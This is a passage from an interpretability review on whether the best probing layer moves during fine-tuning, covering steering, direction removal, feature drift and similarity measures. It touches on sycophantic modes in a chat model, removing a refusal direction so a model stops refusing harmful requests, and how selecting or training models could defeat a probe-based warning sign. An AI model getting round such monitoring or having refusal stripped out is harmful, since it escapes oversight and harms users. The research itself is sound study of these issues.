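Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, made all three kinds of measurement on one model, Google's 42-layer chat model Gemma-2-9B-it. In their study of sycophancy, the model responded to 948 situations with social pressure to agree, each time playing one of four characters described in the system prompt. One character agrees out of warmth, another flatters to win approval, a third gives way to avoid conflict, and the fourth is neutral.

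They recorded activations at every fourth layer from 14 to 34 and measured how clearly the three sycophantic modes separate, using a silhouette score, which is near 1 when clusters are tight and far apart. They also removed 32 directions associated with each mode and measured how much the next-token prediction changed. On their scale, 0 means no more effect than removing random directions, and 1 means as much effect as deleting the layer's whole output. They then applied the logit lens and calculated the KL divergence between each mode's predictions and those of the neutral character.

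| Layer | Separation of the modes | Effect of removing "warmth" | Effect of removing "conflict avoidance" | Divergence of "warmth" from neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.365 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| 22 | 0.266 | 0.063 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| 26 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.67 |
| 30 | 0.142 | 0.008 | 0.006 | 11.40 |

The modes separate best at layer 18, but removing their directions there has almost no effect. Removing them has the largest effect at layer 22 or 26, depending on the mode, and the predicted tokens start to differ only from about layer 23.

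The stages are less clearly separated than they look, though. Linear probes identified the modes with 100% accuracy at every recorded layer, so there is no single layer where probes performed best. When the situation alone prompted the sycophancy, with no character description, accuracy was 96.7% at layer 18 and reached 100% only at later layers. Layers 18 and 22 are also consecutive recorded layers, with no measurements between them.

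Removing the directions has very little effect at any layer. The largest effect, 0.063, is about 6% of the effect of deleting the layer's output. But when Jain and colleagues injected eight of the flattery directions into a neutral run at layer 18, they recovered 98% of the change in behaviour on average. So flattery can be easy to induce at layer 18 but hard to remove there, perhaps because the model carries the same information in several forms.

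The divergence in token predictions for warmth climbs to 18.64 at layer 33 but falls back to 0.11 by layer 40. At that point, the first word of the warm reply is nearly as predictable from the neutral run as it was at layer 22, so "commitment", Jain and colleagues' term for the rise after layer 23, may be too strong. They used the plain logit lens, which could itself have caused some of the spike.

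### Where steering works

Steering is another way to test where a concept affects behaviour. A researcher takes a direction for a behaviour, usually a difference between class averages like Henry's, and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream while the model runs.

Some researchers choose which layer to steer by probe performance, and others by steering at different layers and comparing the effects. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used the second method, without considering probe accuracy, for seven behaviours in four chat models. Raj first steered at every layer in both directions and measured how much the probability of the behaviour's answer changed. Raj then tested the nine layers around the best one at eight strengths and kept the layer with the largest combined gain.

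The chosen layers differed more between models than between behaviours. In the three models with 32 layers, they were 11 to 13 for Llama 2, 12 to 16 for Llama 3.1 and 13 to 15 for Mistral. In Qwen2.5, which has 28 layers, they were 17 to 19. Within Llama 2, the best layer was 11 for survival instinct, 12 for sycophancy and 13 for the other five behaviours. The Qwen2.5 range includes layer 19, where Wu and Wei found truth easiest to decode in a model of the same family and size, but Raj's behaviours did not include truth.

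In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) directly compared the best layers for decoding and steering emotions in three models that process text, sound and images. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) made the same comparison for speaker characteristics in two speech models, Whisper and HuBERT.

| Model and concept | Best layer for decoding | Best layer for steering |
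|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion | 27 | 20 |
| Whisper, speaker's sex or gender | 9 | 23 |
| HuBERT, speaker's age | 13 | 12 |

The correlation across layers between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was 0.64 in HuBERT but only 0.004 in Whisper. So the layer where probe accuracy peaks can be a good guide to where to steer in one model and useless in another, and a researcher would have to test steering to find out which.

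Wang and colleagues describe the causal gap in Qwen2.5-Omni as about 26-fold, which overstates it because the figure compares steering at one layer with steering at four. Steering toward joy at layer 27 raised a classifier's joy score by 0.02, no more than a random direction did, while steering at layers 10, 14, 18 and 22 together raised it by 0.55. Steering at layer 18 alone raised the score by 0.15, about seven times the effect at layer 27, but with only 30 prompts the confidence interval just included zero. Layer 27 is also at a disadvantage because it is the model's last layer, so no later layer can use what the researcher adds there.

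In Wang and colleagues' comparison of three models, the best layer for steering was always between 48 and 74% of the way up, while the best layer for decoding ranged from 29 to 100%. If fine-tuning can change these layers in the same way, the best layer for decoding could move a long way while the layers that control behaviour stay roughly in place. Three models are too few to call the steering range an "architectural invariant", as Wang and colleagues do.

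Decoding was a better guide to where steering works in *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026), which ranked layers by d′, a separation score similar to Henry's. Steering at the top-ranked layer achieved a median of 83% of the improvement available at the best layer, and the best of the top three achieved 97%. These took 5 and 15 steered runs respectively, instead of 110. The models answered multiple-choice questions, where steering only has to change one token, which may be easier than changing the tone of a whole reply. The paper also used d′ rather than accuracy, and d′ can keep rising after a probe has stopped making mistakes.

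*Stories in Space* (2026) shows one way that steering at a well-chosen layer can fail. Its probes worked about as well at layer 9 as at any other layer, but adding the probe's direction there did not change the model's behaviour, because the change to the activations disappeared within a few layers, as probes at later layers showed. Steering over a range of layers made the change last to the output.

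Billa found that the logit lens predicts the effect of steering fairly well. Across the layers of Gemma-2-2B, lens accuracy and steering effect had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 for five kinds of question. But both rise with depth, and the pooled correlation was 0.51 after Billa controlled for depth. Part of the remaining correlation probably comes from how the two were measured, since Billa scored steering by the probability of a single next token and the lens measures how directly a layer supports that token. Still, the result suggests that a shift in lens accuracy would be better evidence about control over the answer than a shift in the probe's peak.

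### Removing what the probe detects

The most direct test of a probe is to delete the direction it uses. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, did this for memorization in Pythia-70M, a very small model that can recite texts such as the opening of a common software licence. They trained a probe to separate memorized passages from paraphrases and tested it on a passage excluded from the probe's training. They then subtracted the accuracy of the same procedure at separating two sets of non-memorized paraphrases. The difference was largest after layer 4 of 6, at 0.643.

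At that layer they removed the probe's direction $\hat{w}$, a vector of length 1, from every activation:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The gap at layer 4 fell to 0.161, but the model still reproduced the memorized passages. Its log-probability on them fell by 0.053 to 0.116 per token, so a typical token became at most 11% less likely. On other text, the log-probability fell by 0.025.

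The model may still use the memorization signal. The signal had partly recovered by layer 6, so later layers can rebuild it from something the edit left behind, and recall may depend on that. But after the edit, the gap averaged 0.193 over all layers, more than the 0.161 at layer 4, so its peak must have moved to another layer, and the model lost almost no recall. Fine-tuning might not produce such a clean change, but evidently a model doesn't always need the peak to stay at the same layer to keep an ability.

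Even a causal method can be a poor guide to where to intervene. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to find which layers of GPT-J, a 28-layer model, mattered for recalling each of 652 facts. They then rewrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer. The tracing results barely helped predict which edits would succeed. At layer 6, the usual choice for editing, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

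Part of the reason is that the average edit score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. An edit can also override a fact without changing the place where the model stores it. So the result does not refute causal tracing as a description of how models recall facts, but it does undermine the assumption that the layer where information is found is the layer to change. Probes give even less support for that assumption, because they involve no intervention.

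### Does a warning sign have to be causal?

A shift in the peak could still be a useful warning sign even if the model never used the concept at that layer, because fine-tuning could both move the peak and damage the model. A falling barometer likewise predicts storms without causing them. The earlier calculation, in which one in six models with a shifted peak was damaged, used only the rates at which the peak moves in damaging and harmless runs, so it didn't depend on the peak layer's causal role. Similarly, using d′ in *Sweep Less, Steer More* avoids most of the search whether or not it identifies the layer the model relies on.

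The reply is sound, but the sign's value then depends entirely on a correlation that nobody has measured, and a correlation without a known mechanism can change when the training does. Suppose a developer moves from general chat data to specialized data, and harmless runs now shift the peak half the time instead of a fifth of the time. If 50 of 1,000 runs are damaging and 40 of those shift the peak, there would be 475 false alarms, and only about one in 13 models with a shifted peak would be damaged. The contrast between Whisper and HuBERT shows how much a probe's usefulness can vary between settings.

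A non-causal sign is also easier to defeat. If developers discard every run with a shifted peak, or train the model to keep the peak in place, they may select for models whose damage doesn't shift the peak. Rupa and Andy's edit moved the peak of a probe's profile with little effect on behaviour, and a similar edit could presumably move a shifted peak back.

An internal signal can be consistent across models and still predict behaviour poorly. Chlenski and colleagues compared how open models distribute their attention over the sentences of a prompt, and found that the patterns agreed closely, with a median $r^2$ of 0.90 between models. They also measured how much each model's answer changed when they deleted a sentence. Attention in one model explained only about 0.5% of the variation in these changes in another model, while the effects of deleting the same sentences in the first model explained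 about 40%.

Causal evidence would give a reason to expect the correlation between peak shift and damage to hold for new kinds of training. A researcher could steer or remove the concept at both the old and the new peak, in the original and the fine-tuned model, and check whether the layer with the most influence had also moved. Swapping layers between the two models would test more directly which layers contain the damage. Without such evidence, any test of the warning sign should include kinds of training that were not used to set the alarm threshold. *The Convergence Gap* leaves to future work the equivalent test of whether its own depth measure, the size of the delay, predicts instruction following, refusal or calibration.

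## What can make the peak layer move during fine-tuning?

The peak layer moves when fine-tuning changes the probe scores unevenly enough for another layer to score highest. This can happen because the old peak layer lost information or because another layer gained some. Damage that affects all layers equally doesn't change their ranking.

### A model with three layers

Suppose that, at each layer, the activations for true and false statements form two bell-shaped clouds of the same spread, with equal numbers of statements in each. Along the best direction, the centres of the clouds are d′ standard deviations apart. The best threshold lies halfway between them, so the best linear probe has an accuracy of

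$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi(d'/2)$$

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. AUROC in this model is $\Phi(d'/\sqrt{2})$. Both rise with d′, so they have the same peak.

Suppose d′ before fine-tuning is 2.0 at layer 12, 2.4 at layer 20 and 2.2 at layer 28. The table shows the best accuracy at each layer before fine-tuning and after each of three different runs.

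| Effect of fine-tuning | Layer 12 | Layer 20 | Layer 28 | Peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 20 |
| d′ halves at layers 20 and 28 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 12 |
| d′ rises to 3.0 at layer 28 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 28 |
| d′ halves at every layer | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 20 |

Losing information in the upper layers moves the peak eight layers earlier, and gaining information at layer 28 moves it eight layers later. Halving d′ at every layer does the most damage but does not move the peak.

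The size of a shift is also a poor guide to the size of the loss. If d′ falls by 10% at layer 20 and stays the same elsewhere, it drops to 2.16, slightly below the value at layer 28. The peak moves eight layers, but the best accuracy available from any layer falls by only two percentage points. In the run that halves d′ everywhere, that accuracy falls by 16 points and the peak doesn't move.

The reason is that the peak depends only on ratios. If fine-tuning multiplies d′ at layer $\ell$ by a factor $r_\ell$, layer 28 overtakes layer 20 when

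$$\frac{r_{28}}{r_{20}} > \frac{2.4}{2.2} \approx 1.09$$

If fine-tuning changes decodability by the same factor at every layer, the peak stays at the same layer even when the concept becomes less decodable. So researchers have to check the peak's height as well as its position. A lower peak at a new layer suggests a loss of decodability, and a higher peak at a new layer suggests a gain. A lower peak at the old layer is also a loss, but researchers would miss it if they only looked for a shift in position.

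Real activations may not be normally distributed, and real probes have limited training data. The model also leaves out sampling noise, which can move a peak by itself. Its least realistic assumption is that each layer can change independently. In a transformer, later layers receive the residual stream from earlier ones, so information lost at layer 20 will often be missing at layer 28 too, unless attention brings it back from another token or later layers make it linearly decodable again.

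### Rotation and fading

To see what fine-tuning might do to d′, it helps to look at individual features. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, describe forgetting as a change in the vectors that encode them. They write the activation at a layer as

$$a(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

where $f_i(x)$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present in the input and $\phi_i$ is the vector that encodes it. Training can rotate $\phi_i$ or change its length, and they call a loss of length fading.

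If all features at a layer rotate together, a frozen probe can fail completely, but a refitted probe works as well as before. This holds for any invertible linear change. With $\delta$ as the difference between the class averages and $\Sigma$ as the covariance within each class,

$$d'^2 = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \delta$$

Multiplying every activation by an invertible matrix $A$ turns $\delta$ into $A\delta$ and $\Sigma$ into $A\Sigma A^\top$, and $A$ cancels when decodability is computed. Such a transformation cannot cause a peak shift, because peak shifts are measured with refitted probes.

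A refitted probe does get worse when features become harder to separate from one another. Masip and colleagues measure this with a feature's allocated capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(\phi_i \cdot \phi_i)^2}{\sum_j (\phi_i \cdot \phi_j)^2}$$

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. If two features of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.5, each has a capacity of 0.8. If one of them then shrinks to half its length, its capacity falls to 0.5. Capacity is only a rough guide to probe performance, because a probe can still separate two overlapping features if the layer has spare dimensions. The overlap becomes unavoidable noise when a layer encodes more features than it has dimensions.

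| Change at one layer | Frozen probe | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| All features rotate together | Gets worse and may fail | Unchanged |
| All activations shrink by the same factor | Ranks examples as before, but its threshold may be wrong | Unchanged |
| The concept's feature rotates toward others in a crowded layer | Usually gets worse | Gets worse |
| The concept's feature fades relative to other features or noise | Gets worse | Gets worse |

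Only the last two changes can move the peak, and only if they are stronger at some layers than at others.

The theory also predicts which features will change. For a simple linear model that learns a new task, the average update to a feature vector is

$$\Delta\phi_i = -\eta\Big(\sum_j \gamma_j s_{ij} - \beta_i\Big)\,w$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $w$ is the new task's readout vector, and $\gamma_j$ is how much that readout relies on feature $j$. The term $s_{ij}$ measures how strongly features $i$ and $j$ are active together in the new data, and $\beta_i$ measures how well feature $i$ predicts the new labels. If feature $i$ is never active in the new data, $s_{ij}$ and $\beta_i$ are both zero and the feature doesn't change. A feature that is often active can change even if it is irrelevant to the new task. By this account, training on data full of factual statements, with a goal unrelated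 to their truth, would be more likely to damage a truth feature than training on data where it is never active. In practice, inactive features can change too, because real features share weights and many optimizers shrink unused weights.

Masip and colleagues tested this with a small model that represented 80 features in 20 dimensions and learned five tasks in sequence. When the tasks used the same features, the old readouts lost 36% of their original accuracy if those features were uninformative for the new task, 33% if they had the opposite meaning, and 21% if they had the same meaning.

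Comparing the old readouts with newly fitted probes shows how much of this was real loss. In an intermediate case, the old readouts lost 26% of their accuracy and the new probes only 12%. When the features kept the same meaning, the new probes lost almost nothing, because the features had only grown longer, which made the old readouts inaccurate. But when the features had the opposite meaning, the new probes still lost 16%, even though the features had grown longer and gained capacity. So a refitted probe's accuracy also depends on how the features are arranged relative to each other, not just on their capacity and length.

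Masip and colleagues expect fading to be more common than rotation in deeper networks. They argue that a feature keeps its direction only if all the layers that compute it stay consistent with one another, while an update to any single layer can shorten it. This argument is only suggestive, because the need for consistency would make rotation likely too. The researchers found some support in a six-layer vision transformer trained to distinguish five pairs of image classes, one pair after another. Features that mattered for earlier pairs became shorter near the output. Rebuilding the old classifiers from the features' new directions should have restored accuracy if rotation were the problem, but it did so only for the first pair.

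In two earlier layers, by contrast, features grew longer and gained capacity. If the truth feature in a language model did the same, its peak would move to an earlier layer. This is speculative, because the vision model was tiny and the experiment included no probe profile. The balance between fading and overlap also depends on the set-up. When all ten image classes shared one output layer, overlap increased more and fading was milder.

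In language models, the measured effect of fine-tuning can depend on which token is probed. Laubrock compared probes for the authorship of a text before and after post-training. Probes on the text's tokens changed little. At the final position, where the model forms its answer, refitted probes still decoded authorship but did less well in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. This suggests that post-training reorganized the authorship information and lost some of it. Probing only the text tokens would have missed most of this change.

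Frozen probes alone cannot distinguish these possibilities. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a typical design. Truth probes fitted to the original model score the activations of its fine-tuned copies, and AUROC is averaged over the layers where the probes had worked. Either rotation or fading could lower that average, and averaging also hides any change in how AUROC varies across layers.

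### Which layers change most

Most fine-tuning changes the layers near the output more than the rest. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, measured this in 240 runs on 15 models with between 125 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Billa recorded activations on the same 290 inputs before and after training, at seven depths, and compared them using the Procrustes distance:

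$$\Delta_P = \min_R \lVert X - YR \rVert$$

$X$ and $Y$ are the two sets of activations, centred and scaled to the same overall size, and $R$ is the rotation that best aligns them. Two sets that differ only by a rotation have a distance of zero. The slope of a straight line fitted to the seven distances is positive if change increases toward the output.

The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods. Some of these runs used higher learning rates in later layers, which would favour a positive slope, but the pattern also appeared with equal rates. How concentrated the change was depended mostly on the type of model. The final layer accounted for 41% of the total change across the seven depths in BERT-base and 98% in GPT-2 medium.

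One explanation is that layers near the output receive larger updates, because the training signal starts there and weakens as it passes back toward the input. To test this, Billa rescaled each layer's update after every training step so that all layers' weights changed by the same proportion, one part in a thousand. The table shows the slopes for two training objectives. Language modelling is next-token prediction, and the contrastive objective (SimCSE) trains the model to give similar vectors to two noisy encodings of the same sentence.

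| Model | Language modelling, ordinary | Language modelling, equal updates | Contrastive, ordinary | Contrastive, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.513 | 0.605 | 0.849 | −0.006 |
| OPT-125m | 0.208 | 0.296 | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| CodeGen-350M | 0.272 | 0.160 | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| Pythia-160m | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.418 | −0.106 |

With equal updates, the slope stayed positive in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and objective that Billa tried, although one slope was only 0.018. For language modelling, the positive slope remained in three of the four models but disappeared in Pythia. Billa at first linked this difference to layer layout, since attention and the MLP run in parallel in Pythia and CodeGen but one after the other in GPT-2 and OPT. But the contrast reversed in larger models, where the slope was 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.099 in OPT-1.3B.

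Larger updates to late layers explain the pattern in some conditions, but not all. I would not conclude much more from the control, for two reasons. First, a positive slope under equal updates can occur even if late layers are not special, because each layer inherits the changes made below it. Second, the negative slopes may partly be artefacts. Billa notes that contrastive training sends almost no signal to the early layers of these models, so the rescaling there mostly amplifies noise.

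Billa's runs also left out instruction tuning and reinforcement learning. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, partly fill that gap by comparing base models with versions that had been through supervised fine-tuning only. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how the two models relate inputs to one another:

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K, K' \rangle}{\lVert K \rVert \, \lVert K' \rVert}$$

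Each entry of the table $K$ is the dot product between the original model's centred activations for two inputs, and $K'$ is the same table for the fine-tuned model. CKA is 1 when the tables are proportional. In the 64-layer, 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to about layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. When the researchers fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter model on another dataset, the attention weights in the final layer changed about twice as much as those in the early layers.

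Procrustes distance and CKA do not measure whether a concept has become easier or harder to decode, but the location of the change affects which peak shifts are likely. Suppose fine-tuning alters only layer 28 in the three-layer model. Halving d′ there leaves the peak at layer 20, while raising it from 2.2 to above 2.4 moves the peak to layer 28. Changes near the output can therefore easily move a mid-depth peak later by raising d′ in late layers, but they can move it earlier only if they extend to the peak layer and lower d′ there.

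The changes from fine-tuning may often not reach the layer where truth is easiest to decode. The relative depths at which Wu and Wei found the peak in the Qwen2.5 models would correspond to layers 41 to 51 in the large OLMo 2 model, which come before the point where CKA starts to fall. A concept that is easiest to decode in the last few layers, as distance was in the model that Hackett and colleagues compared with its robot version, is more likely to be affected.

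### Changes that overall similarity hides

A high similarity score does not rule out a large change in how one concept is represented. Suppose a typical activation has a length of 100, and true and false statements differ by 5 units along a direction perpendicular to everything else. Fine-tuning could erase this difference by moving each activation 2.5 units. The cosine similarity between the old and new activations would still be about 0.9997, but truth would no longer be decodable at that layer.

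*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) found a gap of this kind using sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer chat model, on four tasks and passed the activations through SAEs trained on the original model. After training on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the cosine similarity with the original model at layer 22 was 0.960 for the raw activations and 0.557 for the SAE features. At layer 7 the figures were 0.996 and 0.874, so later layers changed more by this measure too.

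Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 differ by 28% of that length, so the raw change is larger than the similarity suggests. The SAE similarity may exaggerate the change in meaning, because an SAE feature switches on only above a threshold and a small movement can turn it on or off. Random noise of the same size might also lower the SAE similarity considerably.

Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupted more features in early layers, with 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. This evidence is weak because the method took the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarity of the SAE features after safety training still fell further at layer 22 (to 0.707) than at layer 7 (to 0.898).

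In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on six base models and applied them to the chat versions. The SAEs still worked fairly well. Switching from ordinary text to conversations raised the unexplained share of the variance by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3%.

Galichin and colleagues then looked at tokens where the two models' activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, and found that only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. They conclude that post-training mostly changes when existing features activate and creates few new ones, which they call feature drift. Some of the low overlap is due to selecting tokens where the activations differed, but the old dictionary could still reconstruct those activations, which supports the conclusion.

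These tokens made up 13.0% of the total at about 35% of the depth, 17.1% at 55% and 12.7% at 75%. Their share did not rise steadily toward the output across these depths, but Galichin and colleagues did not measure the last quarter of the layers, where Zhao and colleagues saw most of the change.

Features can drift during fine-tuning without changing the depth profile. For both the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 features at layer 15 that responded most selectively to harmful requests. Only five features appeared in both sets. They combined each set into an approximate refusal direction and removed it from the chat model. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features cut the share of safe replies to harmful requests from about 1.0 to 0.1, while removing the one built from the base model's features cut it only to about 0.7. A probe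 refitted to each model could detect harmful requests equally well at layer 15 while relying on largely different features, only some of which control refusal.

### Do the layers that change most matter most?

A large change at a layer is also poor evidence that the layer matters for the model's answers. In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-2-7B, on sentiment classification, question answering and translation. They compared how much layers changed with how much those layers mattered for the models' answers.

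To estimate importance, they used edge attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. It scores each connection from a component $u$ to a later component $v$ by

$$S_{u \to v} = \left| \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L} \cdot \Delta a_v \right] \right|$$

where $\Delta a_v$ is the change in the input to $v$ when $u$ receives a corrupted prompt, such as a film review with its emotional words masked. The gradient $\nabla_{a_v} \mathcal{L}$ estimates how much that change affects the model's preference for the right answer.

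The 400 highest-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were generally not the layers whose attention patterns had changed most. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Logit lens scores also improved mainly in later layers, as one would expect if fine-tuning made the answer easier to read near the output.

Real patching confirmed that the 400 selected connections mattered: corrupting all of them reduced performance by 79 to 86%, depending on the model and task. But corrupting 400 random connections also reduced it by 44 to 67%, so the models' abilities are less localized than they appear from the scores alone.

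Li and colleagues found that training on one task usually hurt performance on a different kind of task, and tended to hurt it more when the two tasks relied on the same connections. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance. This suggests that damage depends on which components change, which cannot be determined from a layer's total change.

Zhao and colleagues found similar evidence when they trained LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights, in selected layers of OLMo 2 models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, adapters in a single intermediate fifth of the layers gave 37.5% accuracy on grade-school maths problems, compared with 28% for adapters in every layer. In the 1-billion-parameter model, training only the last fifth gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for every layer. The last layers, which ordinary fine-tuning changes most, were a poor place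 to teach the new skill. The results also mean that a developer's choice of which layers to train could affect where a concept is most decodable.

Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They fine-tuned a small Qwen2.5 model on harmful medical advice, after which it recommended urgent care less often in emergencies. Measured by CKA, the third-to-last layer changed most. When they replaced the activations there with those of the original model, the rate of urgent-care recommendations rose by 11.8 percentage points. The same replacement at the third layer produced no significant recovery.

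In this case the layer that changed most did affect the behaviour, but the method is biased towards late layers. The residual stream near the output includes the outputs of almost all the layers below, so replacing it there also undoes the effects of their changes, whereas replacing it at the third layer leaves the fine-tuned weights of every later layer in place. The same result could appear even if the harmful change were spread evenly across the model.

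## Does ordinary, successful post-training also move the peak?

Successful post-training moves the peak for some concepts but not for others. In current language models, the best layer for decoding truth has mostly stayed in place through post-training. In BERT, long but successful fine-tuning moved the best measured layer for word order by about 40% of the model's depth, and a small recent study reports shifts of similar size in a chat model. A developer who treated every shift as a sign of damage would get many false alarms.

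### Fine-tuning in the BERT era

Durrani, Sajjad and Dalvi (2021), in *How transfer learning impacts linguistic knowledge in deep NLP models?*, fine-tuned three similar 12-layer models, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. They used six tasks from the GLUE collection of language tests, including labelling film reviews as positive or negative (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). They refitted linear probes at every layer for parts of speech, short phrases and the semantic class of words.

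Fine-tuning BERT mostly left probe accuracy unchanged up to layer 9 and reduced it in the layers above, by an amount that depended on the task. In RoBERTa and XLNet, the decline started as early as layer 5 and was much steeper. Accuracy in the upper layers fell by more than 35% in RoBERTa and 70% in XLNet. Durrani and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning moves linguistic knowledge to the lower layers and leaves the higher ones for the new task.

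"Relocates" is probably too strong, because the lower layers did not become better at encoding these properties. In RoBERTa and XLNet, no layer of a fine-tuned model quite matched the original model's accuracy, although the shortfall was below 2%. The peak can move down just because the upper layers lose information that the lower layers keep. Durrani and colleagues also found that, for a probe with access to the whole network, more of the most useful neurons were in the lower layers after fine-tuning. But that would happen even if the only change was that the upper layers had become less useful.

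Fine-tuning also reduced redundancy, which the best score doesn't show. Before fine-tuning, the 5% of XLNet's neurons that mattered least to the probe identified parts of speech with 91.2% accuracy. After fine-tuning on QNLI, a question-answering task, this fell to 10.3%, while the most useful 5% still reached 94.7%.

Mehrafarin, Rajaee and Pilehvar (2022), in *On the Importance of Data Size in Probing Fine-tuned Models*, objected that such comparisons confuse the type of task with the amount of training. MNLI, with 393,000 training examples, and SST-2, with 67,000, had both caused large losses in the upper layers, while MRPC, a paraphrase task with only 3,600, had not. So they fine-tuned BERT on the full datasets and on samples of 7,000, 2,500 and 1,000 examples, and probed layers 2, 7, 11 and 12.

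The table shows how well a probe could tell whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had swapped places. QQP is the task of recognizing duplicate questions. Layer 2 was never the best of the four layers.

| Fine-tuning data | Accuracy on the task (%) | Probe at layer 7 (%) | Probe at layer 11 (%) | Probe at layer 12 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75.9 | 82.4 | 83.2 |
| QQP, 1,000 examples | 76.9 | 76.5 | 79.9 | 80.2 |
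| QQP, 7,000 examples | 82.4 | 74.4 | 78.6 | 77.5 |
| QQP, all 364,000 | 90.6 | 63.3 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| MNLI, 1,000 examples | 60.2 | 75.1 | 80.9 | 80.1 |
| MNLI, 7,000 examples | 73.7 | 74.3 | 75.9 | 74.4 |
| MNLI, all 393,000 | 83.2 | 68.0 | 65.1 | 63.7 |

With the full datasets, the best measured layer moved from 12 to 7. The true peak could be anywhere from layer 3 to layer 10, because the researchers probed only layer 7 in that range. Across all 19 runs with this probe, the best measured layer stayed at 12 in five, moved to 11 in twelve and moved to 7 in two. The moves to layer 11 mean little, because layers 11 and 12 differed by only 0.8 points in the original model and repeated experiments varied by about one point. Still, an alarm triggered by any movement would have gone off in 14 of the 19 runs.

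The number of training steps mattered more than the variety of the examples. When Mehrafarin and colleagues trained on the small and full datasets for the same number of steps, most of the difference between them disappeared. After a single pass through QQP, layer 11 was still the best of the four layers, at 74.1%. The peak moved to layer 7 only in the run that allowed up to five passes. They also found that fine-tuning the model again on a task with a similar amount of data could reverse the changes.

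Whether those two large shifts count as false alarms depends on what the model is for. These models were the best at their tasks, so by the standards of the time the training had succeeded. But they had also lost information about word order, with the best probe score falling from 83.2% to 63.3% after QQP and 68.0% after MNLI. That loss is harmless in a model that only has to recognize duplicate questions, but it would probably be a fault in a general-purpose chatbot. So the BERT results show that successful training can move the peak, but they are a poor guide to how often it moves in models that have to keep all their other abilities.

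Some of the changes may also come from the choice of which token to probe. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, probed either the first token of a sentence or the average over all tokens. After they trained BERT to recognize grammatical sentences, probe accuracy at detecting swapped words in the upper half of the model rose by 4.7 points with the first token but only 1.5 points with the average. The fine-tuning classifier takes its input from the first token, so training may have gathered information there that the model already had at other positions. A researcher who probed only the first token could easily mistake this for new knowledge in the upper layers.

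### Truth and factual knowledge in current models

The best evidence that ordinary post-training does not move the peak is still Ying and colleagues' finding that truth probes had the same best layer in base and chat models. They recorded every layer in the models with 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, so coarse sampling cannot explain the result there. The geometry of truth changed in these smaller models too. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the AUROC of ordinary truth probes on sycophantic lies fell from 0.74 to 0.59.

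The layers that influence a model's judgement of facts also seem to stay in place. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They patched activations from the true statement into a run on the false one, one token and layer at a time, and mapped how much each patch raised the model's probability of answering "TRUE". These maps show where the relevant information is. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base and chat models' maps correlated at 0.98 to 0.998 on seven datasets, one drawn from post-training data. A version trained only with supervised fine-tuning gave similar results.

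These correlations overstate how similar the models are. Before comparing the maps, Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero, so the two maps automatically agree wherever both effects are weak. Individual entries still differed by up to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a large shift in the most influential layers would have lowered the correlations, and they showed no such drop.

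Du and colleagues also copied activations between the two models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the chat model, but activations from the chat model often failed in the base model. So the chat model could still use the base model's representations and had developed additional ones. The truth direction was similar before and after post-training, but the refusal direction differed. Du and colleagues chose the layer for the truth direction from their patching results and did not compare probe peaks, so their study is only indirect evidence of a stable peak.

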